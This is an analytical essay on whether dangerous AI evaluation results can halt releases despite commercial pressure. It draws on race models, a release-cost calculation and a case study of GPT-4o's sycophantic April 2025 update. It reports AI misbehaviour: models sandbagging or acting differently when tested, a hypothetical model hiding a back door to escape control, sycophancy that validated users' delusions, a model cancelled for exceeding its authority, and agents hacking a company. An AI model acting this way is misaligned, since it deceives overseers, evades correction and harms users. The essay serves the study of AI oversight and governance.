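# Whether detecting danger in an AI system can stop its release under commercial pressure

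## What has to happen between a test result and a stopped release

Companies that build advanced AI systems test them for danger before selling access to them. People disagree about whether a bad result stops a release when a delay would lose the company revenue and help its rivals. They disagree because developers have held some models back after poor tests and released others despite testers' doubts, and because the company that decides is usually the one that loses money by waiting.

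Frontier developers are the companies that train AI systems at or near the highest capability of the day: OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, Anthropic, which makes Claude, Google and a few others. They use evaluations, which are structured tests of what an AI system can do or tends to do. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) was an early statement of the plan to tie release to such tests. Its 21 authors included staff of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, so the plan came in good part from the industry. The paper proposed that evaluation results feed a risk assessment, which would then "inform (or bind)" decisions about training, deployment and security. The dispute is mostly about whether the assessment binds those decisions or only informs them.

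### What the tests measure

Some evaluations measure dangerous capabilities, which are abilities that could cause severe harm if used. Testers might give a model a program with a buffer overflow, a common flaw in how software handles memory, and see whether the model can write code that exploits it. Other evaluations test for misalignment, a system's tendency to act against the instructions or intentions of those responsible for it. In a honeypot evaluation, for example, testers put the model in a situation where it could do harm apparently unobserved, and watch what it does.

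Shevlane and colleagues propose, as a rule of thumb, that developers treat a model as highly dangerous if its capabilities would be sufficient for extreme harm, assuming that somebody misuses it or that it is misaligned. (By "extreme" they mean roughly tens of thousands of deaths, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.) Once tests find such capabilities, the developer has to show that it has very strong controls against misuse, and very strong assurance that the model will behave as intended, before deploying it. They expected assurance to be the harder requirement to meet. If a model says "I do not object to being shut down", testers have little evidence of how it would act with a real opportunity to avoid shutdown.

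### From finding to stop

Testing can prevent harm by stopping a release only if five conditions are met: testers detect the danger, the people who decide on release believe the finding, they choose to act on it, they stick to that choice as costs mount, and no rival can cause the same harm anyway. Suppose, for illustration, that each condition were met four times in five, independently of the others. All five would then be met about one time in three (0.8^5 ≈ 0.33). The real conditions are not independent, since the same commercial pressure affects several of them at once, but the calculation illustrates how the process can fail often even if each step usually succeeds.

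A clean test result is weak evidence that an AI system is safe. Barnett and Thiergart (2024) argue in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* that evaluations establish only a lower bound on what a model can do. A model may fail a test because the testers didn't know how to get the best out of it. Their example is CyberSecEval 2, a set of security tasks on which OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited 5% of the buffer overflows. A later project, Naptime, gave the same model better supporting tools, and the figure rose to 71% on a single attempt and 100% with several.

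Honeypot tests for misalignment also have limits, since they can catch bad behaviour but cannot establish that there is none. A model that can tell a test from ordinary use may behave differently in each, and might even score low on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. *Anthropic warns AI may pose 'existential risks to humanity' in IPO filing* (Wang and Soni, 2026) quotes a draft of the prospectus for Anthropic's share sale, which called models' possible awareness of tests "a significant limitation on our ability to assess model safety". The company also acknowledged that new models could arrive too quickly for it to evaluate and safeguard them, according to *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* (CBS News, 2026).

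A clean result still has some value. Barnett and Thiergart accept that testers who search harder than any likely attacker could, in principle, assess the risk of misuse from an existing model. They think current evaluations fall well short of this, and they see no comparable way to assess the risk from a system that acts on its own.

When a test shows that a model has a dangerous capability, the result is hard to deny, but its meaning outside the laboratory is open to argument. Barnett and Thiergart say it is unclear how far a capability shown in one setting carries over to another. An executive can therefore treat the result as a quirk of the test, and a launch date gives them a reason to do so. According to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*, Anthropic told investors that it regularly makes judgement calls about whether a model is safe enough to release, and that it cannot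 guarantee it will correctly identify the capabilities it ought to restrict. Shevlane and colleagues suggested using evaluators who are independent of the teams building the models and who report directly to the organisation's leaders. This would help findings reach those leaders but would not oblige them to accept the findings.

A developer can accept that a model is dangerous and still release it if it expects to gain more than it risks. Developers publish safety frameworks partly to settle this decision in advance, by setting thresholds of capability or risk at which they say they will add protections or halt. But a company can usually rewrite its own framework. A rule is binding if the developer cannot waive it alone and breaking it brings a penalty or blocks the release. Shevlane and colleagues recommended that policymakers build evaluations into regulation so that models posing extreme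 risks are not deployed.

A decision to stop also gets more expensive each week. In a footnote, Shevlane and colleagues advised developers to prepare for this by not promising customers or investors a certain model by a certain date, and by keeping other useful projects ready for computers that a paused training run would leave idle. Three years later, Anthropic's contracts for computing power and other infrastructure could total $807 billion, according to a New York Times tally reported in *Seven numbers that explain Anthropic's business after IPO announcement* (Muppidi and Hirsch, 2026). If the company cannot cancel a contract, it pays whether or not it uses the capacity.

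Even if a developer cancels a release for good, this may prevent little if somebody else releases an equivalent model. The research institute Epoch AI, cited in Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*, estimates that freely downloadable models are only about four months behind the closed ones that companies sell. If so, a lone developer that cancels a model may delay the point when anyone can download one of similar general ability by about four months, or less if a direct competitor is level with it. A particular dangerous skill could lag by more or less than overall performance does. Four months might be quite valuable if software makers used them to fix flaws, but a developer might also conclude that so short a delay makes holding back pointless. Shevlane and colleagues noted that warning competitors can backfire, because rivals who learn of a worrying result also learn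 that a stronger product is coming, and may cut their own safety work to keep up.

### What people call stopping

Stopping a release after a bad test result can mean several things. The plainest is cancellation, where the developer never releases the model. OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra in late September 2026, though Bloomberg (2026) reported the release of a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, less than two months later. In a delay, the developer still plans to proceed once it has fixed something. *What Anthropic's IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (The Indian Express, 2026) reports that Anthropic put off training a powerful new model over security concerns.

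A developer can restrict access by giving the model only to selected partners, or it can add safeguards, such as a filter on dangerous requests, and then release the model widely. In both cases people outside the company are using the model, so neither is a stop in the strict sense. Either may still be a sensible response. Shevlane and colleagues listed adjusting the deployment plan alongside recommending against deployment, but warned that even a scaled-back deployment could pose extreme risk if the model were sufficiently capable and poorly aligned.

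By the time a developer withdraws a released model, the model may already have caused harm. Anthropic told investors that it might discover some capabilities only once a model was in use, and might then have to "withdraw, retrain, or modify deployed models at significant expense" (quoted in The New Republic, *Anthropic's Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects*, 2026).

Whether a developer can withdraw a model depends on how it was released. In a limited release, a few outside organisations get access. In a public release, anyone can sign up, but the model normally runs on computers that the developer or its partners control, so the developer can watch for misuse, tighten the filters or switch the service off. If the developer publishes the weights, which are the numbers a model learns in training, it cannot recall the copies, and anyone who has one can run and retrain the model without the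 developer's filters. Barnett and Thiergart add that published or leaked weights put attackers in essentially the same position as evaluators, which removes the advantage that tests for misuse depend on.

Internal deployment comes before any of these. It is a developer's use of a system for its own work, typically writing code and doing research. A company can cancel a release and keep using the model in-house. Shevlane and colleagues thought that internal use of highly capable models could require evaluation beforehand. Barnett and Thiergart go further, arguing that merely training a powerful misaligned model and using it inside the company could lead to a catastrophic loss of control. Stopping the release would come too late to prevent that. Theft matters too, because a thief who copies the weights of an unreleased model has in effect published them.

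### The money in late 2026

Commercial pressure is the revenue, market share, investment or standing that a developer expects to lose by delaying or cancelling a release. The figure usually quoted is annualised revenue, or run rate, which is often one month's sales multiplied by twelve. Reuters, in *OpenAI's Sep annualised revenue nears $50 billion, below earlier estimate* (2026), put OpenAI's at almost $50 billion for September and Anthropic's at more than $65 billion for July, citing unnamed sources for both. OpenAI had earlier indicated to investors that its September figure would approach $70 billion. Anthropic counts sales made through cloud partners such as Amazon and OpenAI does not, so the two companies' figures are only roughly comparable.

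Anthropic listed its shares on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. It raised $81.3 billion, and the first day's closing price valued it at about $1.3 trillion on outstanding shares, according to The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026). OpenAI had put off its own listing and raised money privately. CNA's *OpenAI gets $11 billion funding at $1.25 trillion valuation, source says*, citing unnamed sources, reported that by 6 November the company had closed on the first $11 billion of an original target of up to $30 billion, at a valuation of $1.25 trillion.

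These valuations depend on a steady supply of new models. Wang and Soni report that Anthropic told investors that new models drive usage and therefore revenue, and that it described a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of releases as inherent to staying at the frontier. More than 80% of its revenue in the last quarter before the listing came from models less than six months old, according to Yeni Şafak. Some customers would have kept paying for older models during a six-month hold, so Anthropic would not have lost all of that revenue. But many customers have no long-term contract and can switch to another provider.

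Customers can usually go elsewhere, because no company stays in front for long. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's revenue passed OpenAI's for the first time, at $11.5 billion against $6.7 billion, according to Reuters. The commentator thezvi thought, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, that Anthropic's models lost ground in practical quality over the summer and that Opus 5.5 put the company clearly ahead again in September. In November, days before Anthropic's listing, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and claimed that it beat Anthropic's most powerful Fable model on a benchmark of multistep professional work, at a fraction of the cost. A developer that delays a release by two or three months in this market can expect to fall behind.

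On the day of Anthropic's listing, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company would take "as long as is necessary" to have confidence in its systems and would bend to neither business nor political pressure, WGCU reported in *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026). He and his six co-founders hold 50.1% of the votes, which helps him keep that promise because outside shareholders cannot easily overrule them. Voting control does not protect the company from competitors, however, and the prospectus convinced thezvi that Anthropic will not slow the frontier on its own. Commercial pressure can also favor caution, because a dangerous model can cost its developer money. OpenAI postponed its listing after its AI agents hacked another company.

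### Which findings become public

Outsiders see only a selection of test results. Developers usually publish these in a system card, a document that accompanies a new system and describes its tests and safeguards. A model that is never released often won't get one. Otherwise the public depends on incidents, lawsuits and insiders who talk. Outsiders therefore miss successes, when a company quietly drops a model after a bad test, as well as failures, when executives quietly overrule a tester and no visible harm follows. The public learned of Anthropic's delayed training run from a document the company filed in order to sell shares.

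The publicly known cases are probably a biased sample, though it is hard to say in which direction overall. A developer has good reason to publicise a stop that makes it look careful and little reason to reveal a warning it ignored, while a disgruntled former employee has the opposite incentives. Nobody outside the companies knows how many bad results there were in total, so the known cases cannot be used to estimate how often such a result stops a release.

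## Why a developer that knows of a danger may still release

A test can change what a developer believes about its model, but the decision to release also depends on what the developer stands to gain and lose. The company collects much of the benefit of a release, while other people bear most of the harm if something goes badly wrong. A risk can therefore be worth taking for the company but not for society as a whole. If a test reveals such a risk, the company has no commercial reason to act on the result, however accurate the test is. This is the main argument that detection is not enough without enforcement.

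### The release calculation

Suppose that releasing a new model promptly is worth $2 billion to its developer, compared with holding it back. Call this V. A disaster would cost the developer $50 billion in damages, lost customers and lost share value, which we can call h. It would cost everyone together, including the developer, $500 billion. If p is the probability that the release causes the disaster, the developer gains V and expects to lose p × h. It does better by stopping only if

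p > V/h = 2/50 = 4%.

A developer that counted all the harm would stop above 2/500, or 0.4%.

Now suppose that testers put the risk at 1%. Release brings the developer $2 billion and costs it an expected $0.5 billion, so it releases the model, although the expected cost to everyone is $5 billion. It does so even though the testers measured the danger correctly and convinced the executives. For any estimate between 0.4% and 4%, the developer still profits from release while the expected cost to everyone exceeds $2 billion. Good testing can even make things worse. A developer that feared a 5% risk would have held the model back, but if tests lower its estimate to 2%, it releases a model with an expected harm of $10 billion.

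An outside rule works by changing how much the developer expects to gain from releasing. At a risk of 1%, the developer expects to gain $1.5 billion, so a fine larger than that would stop the release if it were certain to be imposed. If the regulator caught only half of all violations, the fine would have to be twice as large. The regulator would still need the test, because without it nobody would know whether the risk is above 0.4%.

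The calculation is simplified. Real tests don't produce a precise probability of disaster, and disasters vary in size. A developer can often delay or add safeguards, which might remove most of the risk for a fraction of V. The example also assumes that executives care only about expected money, that a model is harmless if the company doesn't release it, and that the company could pay $50 billion. A developer that would go bankrupt first has less to lose, so its threshold is higher. The calculation also ignores the benefit to users. If the model were worth another $3 billion to them, the threshold for everyone together would rise from 0.4% to 1%.

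These complications shift the two thresholds, but a gap remains between them as long as the developer's share of the harm is smaller than its share of the benefit.

### If a rival will release anyway

Developers often defend a risky release by saying that someone else would do it if they didn't. Suppose that, if the release would cause a disaster, there is a 90% chance that a rival would cause the same disaster anyway. Stopping then prevents only a tenth of the expected harm. Even a developer that counts all the harm now stops only if 0.1 × p × $500 billion exceeds $2 billion. That requires a risk above 4%, the same threshold as for the selfish developer in the first calculation.

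A selfish developer may become even less cautious. Suppose a disaster would cost it $50 billion no matter which company caused it, perhaps because governments would shut down the whole industry. Stopping would then save it only a tenth of that sum in expectation, so the probability of disaster at which it would stop rises to 40%.

The 90% figure combines two claims, that the rival will release and that its model will cause the same disaster. The second is plausible for misuse, because a criminal who can't get one model to find flaws in a hospital's software can use an equivalent model. It is less plausible when the danger is that a model will misbehave in its own way. If each of two companies' models has an independent 2% chance of causing a disaster, holding one back roughly halves the total risk, even if the rival releases.

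Developers that expect each other to release can also make that expectation true by acting on it. Suppose two developers have equivalent models with the same 2% risk, and both count all the harm. Each is 90% sure that the other will release, so each calculates that stopping would prevent $1 billion of expected harm at a cost of $2 billion. Both release, and together they gain at most $4 billion and cause an expected $10 billion of harm. If each had been sure that the other would stop, both would have stopped, because the 2% risk is well above the 0.4% at which expected harm would equal the cost of stopping.

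### A race in which every team knows the risk

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents an early formal model of this problem. Several teams race to build the first powerful AI system. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's system works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

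A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. At e = 0, a team doesn't care who wins. At e = 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

The pressure on safety is easiest to see when no team knows any team's capability, including its own. If a team lowers its safety level s by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning is worth s × e more than losing to an equally safe rival, where e is the enmity between teams. But the team also adds ε to the risk of disaster in the one case in n where it would have won anyway, where n is the number of teams. The gain and the loss balance at s = μ/(en), or at full safety if that number is above 1. More teams and more enmity therefore mean less safety. A larger μ means more safety, because skill then matters more relative to cutting corners.

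Armstrong and colleagues also solved the race for teams that know only their own capability, and for teams that know everyone's. With μ = 2, their formulas give these probabilities of disaster:

| Enmity | Teams | No team knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 1 | 5 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
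| 0.5 | 5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |

Knowing how capable each team is can make a race to develop AI more dangerous. When every team's capability is visible to all, the leader takes only as many precautions as it can without losing its lead. If the second-placed team is close behind, the leader gives up nearly all its precautions. A team that knows nothing about capabilities can't tell whether the race is close, so it has less reason to take risks.

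Both findings have exceptions. When μ and enmity are low, the race can be safer if teams know everyone's capability than if they know only their own. Extra teams can also lower the risk when each team knows only its own capability and μ is high. With μ = 5 and enmity of 0.5, the risk falls from 3% with two teams to about 1.3% with five, because only weak teams skimp on safety in that case and a weak team is unlikely to beat four others.

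Each team in this model chooses its own risk of disaster and knows exactly what it is, so a better test would change nothing. But the result depends on the strong assumptions that the first team to finish wins the whole prize, that only the winner's safety matters, and that any added safety slows a team down. In the AI market of 2026, companies in second place still earn billions and often retake the lead, which should weaken the incentive to risk disaster. The teams also choose only once, so none of them can respond when another reduces its safety.

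In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) drop that last assumption. In their model, two profit-seeking firms can speed up, slow down or pause development at any time, and each sees what the other does. Safety research advances at a steady rate. Whenever the more capable firm gets ahead of safety research, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits.

If the risk is low, the firms race. If it is high enough, racing regardless of what the other does no longer makes sense, and the firms can keep each other to a pace that safety research can match. At intermediate levels of risk, either outcome is possible, depending on what each firm expects the other to do. In one example from this middle range, a leader that slows down against a rival that always races ends up only about 1.5% worse off than if it had raced, but that is enough to make a profit-maximising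 firm race.

This is the best formal case that companies might stop without an outside rule. But the firms in the model respond only to the threat to their own profits. They still race when the risk is low, even if everyone else would find that risk unacceptable. The release calculation has the same gap.

Fudenberg and Koh also find that hidden capabilities make restraint harder, because a firm that secretly speeds up can build a bigger lead before its rival finds out. Knowledge of capabilities is dangerous in the 2013 model because a team can use it only to decide how much safety to give up, but in the newer model a firm can also use it to retaliate, and the prospect of retaliation discourages cheating. The newer model is probably closer to the situation of real developers because they release several AI models a year, although they can't easily see what rivals are running in-house.

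Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, tries to separate the effect of competition from the effect of bearing only part of the harm. In the model, three labs race through a dangerous period of AI development, and a catastrophe at any of them wipes out all three. Slowing down gives safety research more time, which reduces the cumulative hazard (the sum of the monthly risks). If the labs maximised their joint payoff, they would accept another month of delay if it cut this total by at least 0.0025. If they chose separately, with no prize for finishing first, they would require a cut of 0.0075, because each counts only a third of the hazard it adds. With the prize, they would require a cut of 0.083, about 33 times the joint threshold.

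The direction of the effect is more believable than its size, because that last number depends largely on assumptions. Gan assumed that racing labs put half their computing power into making models more capable, then set the strength of the prize to produce that result. The scenario also starts from a 75% probability of catastrophe, taken from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. If the starting probability is 25%, the racing labs' figure drops to about 7 times that of the common rule.

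### An experiment with people

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) studied how people behave in a race like this. They paired up 338 online participants, each playing a company. In every round, players chose either Safe development, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and earned them more immediately. The race ended at an unpredictable point after at least five rounds, and the player in front won 100 points. But the winner could lose everything, with a probability that rose with the share of rounds in which they had chosen Unsafe, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group.

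In a race of nine rounds, the average length, two players who always choose Safe earn 59 points each. If both always choose Unsafe and the maximum risk is 60%, each can expect only about 27. But a player who always chooses Safe against an Unsafe rival gets 5.4, so a player who expects the rival to choose Unsafe has reason to do the same.

Players could see their accumulated risk on the screen, but those facing a maximum risk of 90% chose Unsafe about as often as those facing 60%, contrary to the researchers' preregistered prediction. Players' general willingness to take risks didn't predict their choices either.

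Players did seem to respond to their rivals. When two players were level and one had just chosen Safe, that player's odds of choosing Unsafe next were about 1.8 times as high if the rival had just chosen Unsafe. Players who had fallen behind also tended to take more risks. The researchers found these patterns only after their original predictions had failed, so the patterns need to be tested in a repeat experiment. Online volunteers playing for points are also very different from a board of directors, and their gambles could hurt only themselves. Still, the experiment fits the idea that telling people the risk may not change their behavior much if they are worried about losing.

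Replacing the volunteers with AI systems still gives only weak evidence about what companies would do. In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) had language models play the same game. A model could recite the rules correctly while losing track of the race or miscalculating the payoffs, and changing the format of its answers could change its choices.

### When the company catches an escape attempt

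So far the developer has known the size of the risk. With misalignment, it will usually have to argue about what it has seen. Buck Shlegeris, who runs the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, considered an extreme case in his 2024 essay *Would catching your AIs trying to escape convince AI developers to slow down or undeploy?*

Shlegeris imagined a company that already relies on AI systems for most of its research. It catches a copy of its model apparently trying to escape the company's control, for example by hiding a back door in the code it is writing. The safety staff want to shut the model down. Their colleagues reply that AI systems do strange things all the time, that this was one incident among a vast number of ordinary tasks, and that the model may have been imitating a story from its training data. The model is also doing extremely valuable work, and competitors are close behind.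 Shlegeris doubted that the safety staff would win this argument.

The colleagues needn't be stupid or dishonest, as an example with made-up numbers shows. Suppose the company initially thought there was a 5% chance that the model was working against it, and that such an incident was ten times as likely if the model was hostile. After the incident, the company should raise its estimate to about 34%. If it also believes that its monitoring would prevent a hostile model from causing a disaster 95% of the time, its estimate of the risk of disaster rises from 0.25% to about 1.7%. With the costs from the release calculation, the company carries on, even though it believes there is about a one in three chance that the model is working against it.

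The conclusion depends on how much the company trusts its monitoring. If it thought its defences would work only 80% of the time, it would put the risk at nearly 7% and stop. A second and third attempt would also be harder to explain away. Shlegeris's argument is therefore strongest for a single ambiguous incident at a company that trusts its precautions, which may well be the first kind of incident a company faces.

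In *The AI Eval Political Economy*, Anton Leicht, who writes about AI policy, describes a similar dispute over ordinary tests. When a model schemes in a test, people who already worry about scheming AI take the result as confirmation, while sceptics reply that the testers set the model up to do it. Both sides can come away from the same result more confident, which makes it hard to agree on what result should block a release.

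Leicht also worries that if developers keep publishing alarming results and then releasing the models anyway, people will learn that such results have no consequences. The next time testers object, a sceptic can point out that they also sounded worried about earlier models, which did no great damage. Leicht thinks the testers would share some of the blame. They should loudly call for a halt if the results reveal serious danger now, but if the results only show where the technology is heading, reporting them dramatically invites accusations of raising false alarms. He suggests attaching a clear recommendation to the results, ranging from "don't release this at all" to "release this with no limitations".

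When testers warn of a small risk and a model is released without disaster, this is only weak evidence that the warning was wrong. If ten models each carried a 1% risk of disaster and developers released them all, there would be a 90% chance of no disaster (0.99^10 ≈ 0.90), even if every warning had been correct. The same record would count heavily against a tester who had predicted disaster each time, which is a good reason for testers to say how likely they think the harm is.

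### What could make a developer stop without a rule

Customers could refuse to buy from a developer with a reputation for dangerous products, which would lower V or raise h. To make the developer in the example stop at a 1% risk, they would have to raise the cost of a disaster from $50 billion to $200 billion, or cut the value of prompt release from $2 billion to $0.5 billion. This is most plausible when the customers would suffer the harm themselves. A bank has good reason to avoid an AI agent that might delete its records, but a firm that uses a model to write code loses little if criminals use the same model to attack somebody else. Investors can also punish a developer, as OpenAI's postponed listing suggests, but in that case the cost came after the harm.

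An insurer would have to charge at least $5 billion to cover the full $500 billion at a 1% risk. That is more than the release is worth, so a developer that had to buy the insurance would give up the release or make the model safer. But a developer with no legal duty to insure can decline, and it's doubtful that any insurer could pay a $500 billion claim.

Employees have more immediate power. They may know about a bad result before outsiders do, and a company can't easily release a model if the people who run it refuse to help. But the most worried employees are also the most likely to resign. Each resignation leaves the remaining staff a little less worried on average, so resigning one by one could make the next risky release easier. A joint refusal before the launch would disrupt the company much more.

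Publishing the result raises h, because the developer can't claim ignorance if a disaster follows. It may also lower V, because cautious customers may wait. However, Leicht notes that alarming capability results also help developers by showing how powerful the product is, so publication could instead raise V. A company that must publish whatever it finds also has a reason to test less thoroughly.

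Even a developer that cares about everyone may have reason to release a dangerous model, because stopping may hand the lead to a careless rival. Suppose a disaster would cause $500 billion in harm, the careful company's model has a 1% risk of causing one, the rival's has a 3% risk, and only the market leader's model is used widely enough to matter. On these assumptions, the careful company should release, because letting the rival take the lead would raise the expected harm from $5 billion to $15 billion.

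But the argument works only if the rival's model would replace the careful company's. If people would use both widely, stopping removes the 1% risk and leaves the rival's 3% unchanged. The developer must also be right that it is more careful than its competitors, who may believe the same about themselves. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) gives the example of Elon Musk, who presented his company xAI as a necessary correction to the misalignment he saw at OpenAI and Google. xAI added another competitor, and in the 2013 race model an extra team usually raises the risk.

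Gan estimates what happens when one of three labs almost stops its capability research. In the main scenario, the other two cut the share of computing power they spend on such research from 50% to 35%, and the probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%. It would fall to 6% if all three labs followed the same limit. Gan stresses how much less one lab achieves alone, but a drop of 18 percentage points would be enormous for anyone who counted all the harm. The drop isn't guaranteed, because the rivals could respond to a slight slowdown by speeding up if the prize for winning were smaller relative to what the labs already have. The three labs in the model are also equally careful, so the estimate doesn't show whether a careful developer should stop when its closest rival is reckless.

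## GPT-4o in 2025: testers' doubts outweighed by user data

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, ChatGPT's default model, although some of its own testers had doubts about it. OpenAI began withdrawing the update four days later. The update made the model sycophantic, meaning that it tried to please users even when this was dishonest or bad for them. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), as well as flattering people, the new version validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

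GPT-4o's sycophancy was a form of misalignment, because OpenAI's published rules for its models discouraged it. It was far less dangerous than the disasters in the release calculation, but outsiders know an unusual amount about how the company made the decision. OpenAI published its account within a week of starting the withdrawal. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) added details in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation that drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees.

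### What changed in training

OpenAI shapes a model's behaviour partly through reinforcement learning. The model writes responses to a prompt, the company scores them with several reward signals, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. Some signals reflect whether an answer is correct or safe, and others reflect whether users like it. The model's behaviour depends on how much weight each signal gets.

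For the April update, OpenAI added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's replies. It also made changes involving fresher data and the chatbot's memory of a user. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. The company's early assessment was that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

The system prompt, the written instructions a model receives before a conversation, may have made the sycophancy worse. Fortune (2025) reported that a user called Pliny had compared the prompts from before and after the fix. The earlier prompt included an instruction to "try to match the user's vibe", and the later one included an instruction to avoid "ungrounded or sycophantic flattery".

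### What the tests showed and what the testers thought

Engineers made many versions of the update and kept the handful that scored best for intelligence and safety. OpenAI then ran an A/B test, giving different versions to different groups of users and comparing the results. A version known internally as HH was the clear winner. Users preferred its responses and were more likely to come back to it daily, four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries. Results also looked good in OpenAI's offline tests, which use prepared questions and don't involve users.

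Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, still had to review HH. Its members judged a new model by talking to it at length, which OpenAI informally calls a "vibe check". According to one member, the team said that HH felt off because it was too eager to keep the conversation going and validated users in over-the-top language.

OpenAI and three of its employees disagree about how clear this warning was. OpenAI says that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during hands-on testing, and that some testers were more concerned about a change in tone and style. The employees told the Times that Model Behavior had created an internal Slack channel to discuss the sycophancy. Both accounts could be true if the testers discussed the problem among themselves and passed on a vaguer complaint. OpenAI has an interest in describing the warning as vague, and the employees may remember it as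 clearer than it was because they know what happened next.

OpenAI says it had to decide whether to withhold the update "based only on the subjective flags of the expert testers". It launched the update because users in the trial had responded well. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, oversaw the update, but neither OpenAI nor the Times has said who made the final decision.

### From launch to withdrawal

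OpenAI began the rollout on Thursday 24 April and finished it the next day. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that the update had "improved both intelligence and personality". Users started complaining almost immediately. One mockingly asked about opening a "soggy cereal cafe", and ChatGPT replied that the idea "has potential". Fortune described a screenshot in which another user said they felt like both "god" and a "prophet", and the chatbot answered, "That's incredibly powerful."

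By Sunday, OpenAI had concluded that something was wrong. It changed the system prompt late that night to reduce the flattery, and on Monday it started restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI could act this fast because the model ran on computers it controlled.

The previous version, GG, had problems too. OpenAI had released it in late March, and Altman said that "the last couple of" updates had made ChatGPT "too sycophant-y and annoying". Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the company didn't want to go back any further because it would have lost GG's gains in maths, science and coding. After the rollback, OpenAI said in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that users now had a version "with more balanced behavior". GG was more balanced than HH, but hundreds of millions of people were again using a model that OpenAI's chief executive considered too sycophantic.

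The Times found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, and some families have sued OpenAI over deaths. HH was available for only a few days, so it probably had little to do with most of these cases, which are better evidence about the versions that OpenAI kept.

### Why users liked the fault

A thumbs-up records that a user liked a reply when they read it. Someone who asks whether their business plan is good may be unable to judge it themselves, and so unable to tell deserved praise from flattery. If they lose their savings a year later, they are unlikely to go back and change the rating. OpenAI acknowledged that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

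Return visits can be even more misleading. If a lonely person comes back every day because ChatGPT has become their only confidant, the company's figures improve. OpenAI had some reason to worry about this before April. In late 2024, its researchers and a team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology studied 981 people who used ChatGPT daily for a month, and the heaviest users had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. People who were already struggling may have used it more, so the study doesn't prove that heavy use harmed them, but it was a good reason not to assume that a version people used more was better for them.

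The trial was also a poor check on the training, because OpenAI had trained the model partly on users' ratings and then judged it partly by other users' ratings. A model that had learned to win approval through flattery would get high ratings from both groups. The testers judged the model by a different standard, so their disagreement with the ratings was more informative than another round of ratings would have been.

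Small trials are also bad at detecting rare harm. OpenAI later estimated that 0.07% of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. It said only that its trial was small, but if the trial had included 10,000 people, about seven would have shown such signs at that rate. If a sycophantic model doubled that number to 14, the average rating would barely change, and some of the extra seven might well give the model a thumbs-up.

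### Why the testers couldn't block the launch

OpenAI had safety tests that could block a release, but these mostly covered harm by malicious users, such as someone seeking help with a cyberattack, whereas sycophancy can hurt a person who has asked for nothing improper. The company also tested for deception and hallucination (stating falsehoods as fact), but it used those results more to track progress than to block launches.

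OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy. Its researchers were studying related problems, such as users' emotional reliance on the chatbot, but that work hadn't become part of the release process. Anthropic had developed a sycophancy test in 2022, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries.

The testers therefore had no score to cite and no threshold the company had promised to respect. They had to persuade someone to reject a product that had done well on every available measure.

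### Whether OpenAI kept its promise

In its May account, OpenAI called the launch "the wrong call" and promised to formally treat hallucination, deception, unreliability and personality problems as possible grounds for blocking a launch. It said it would block launches on the basis of testers' impressions even when A/B tests looked good. It also promised to add sycophancy tests, let volunteers try some models earlier, and announce even small updates along with their known limitations.

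There is decent evidence that OpenAI started measuring sycophancy. In the system card for GPT-5, which replaced GPT-4o as the default in August 2025, OpenAI claimed significant advances in reducing it. When some users found the new model cold, OpenAI made it friendlier. According to the company's announcement, quoted in the forum post *Mob Rule and Sycophancy*, internal tests had shown "no rise in sycophancy compared to the previous GPT-5 personality", the kind of comparison OpenAI had lacked in April.

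In October, OpenAI said it would add emotional reliance and mental health emergencies other than suicide to its standard safety tests for future models. In an addendum to the GPT-5 system card, OpenAI reported that, by its own measurements, work with more than 170 mental health experts had reduced undesirable responses by 65–80%. An outside team of Stanford psychiatrists and Common Sense Media, a group that reviews technology for families, also found GPT-5 better than GPT-4o at detecting mental health problems, though GPT-5 still missed harmful patterns that developed over long conversations.

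It is much harder to tell whether a bad result would stop a launch. The best evidence would be an update that users liked but OpenAI held back because testers found it sycophantic, and no such case seems to be publicly known. OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra in 2026 because the model exceeded its authority, which shows that the company can refuse to release a model over its behaviour. But exceeding authority is easier to recognise as dangerous than excessive praise.

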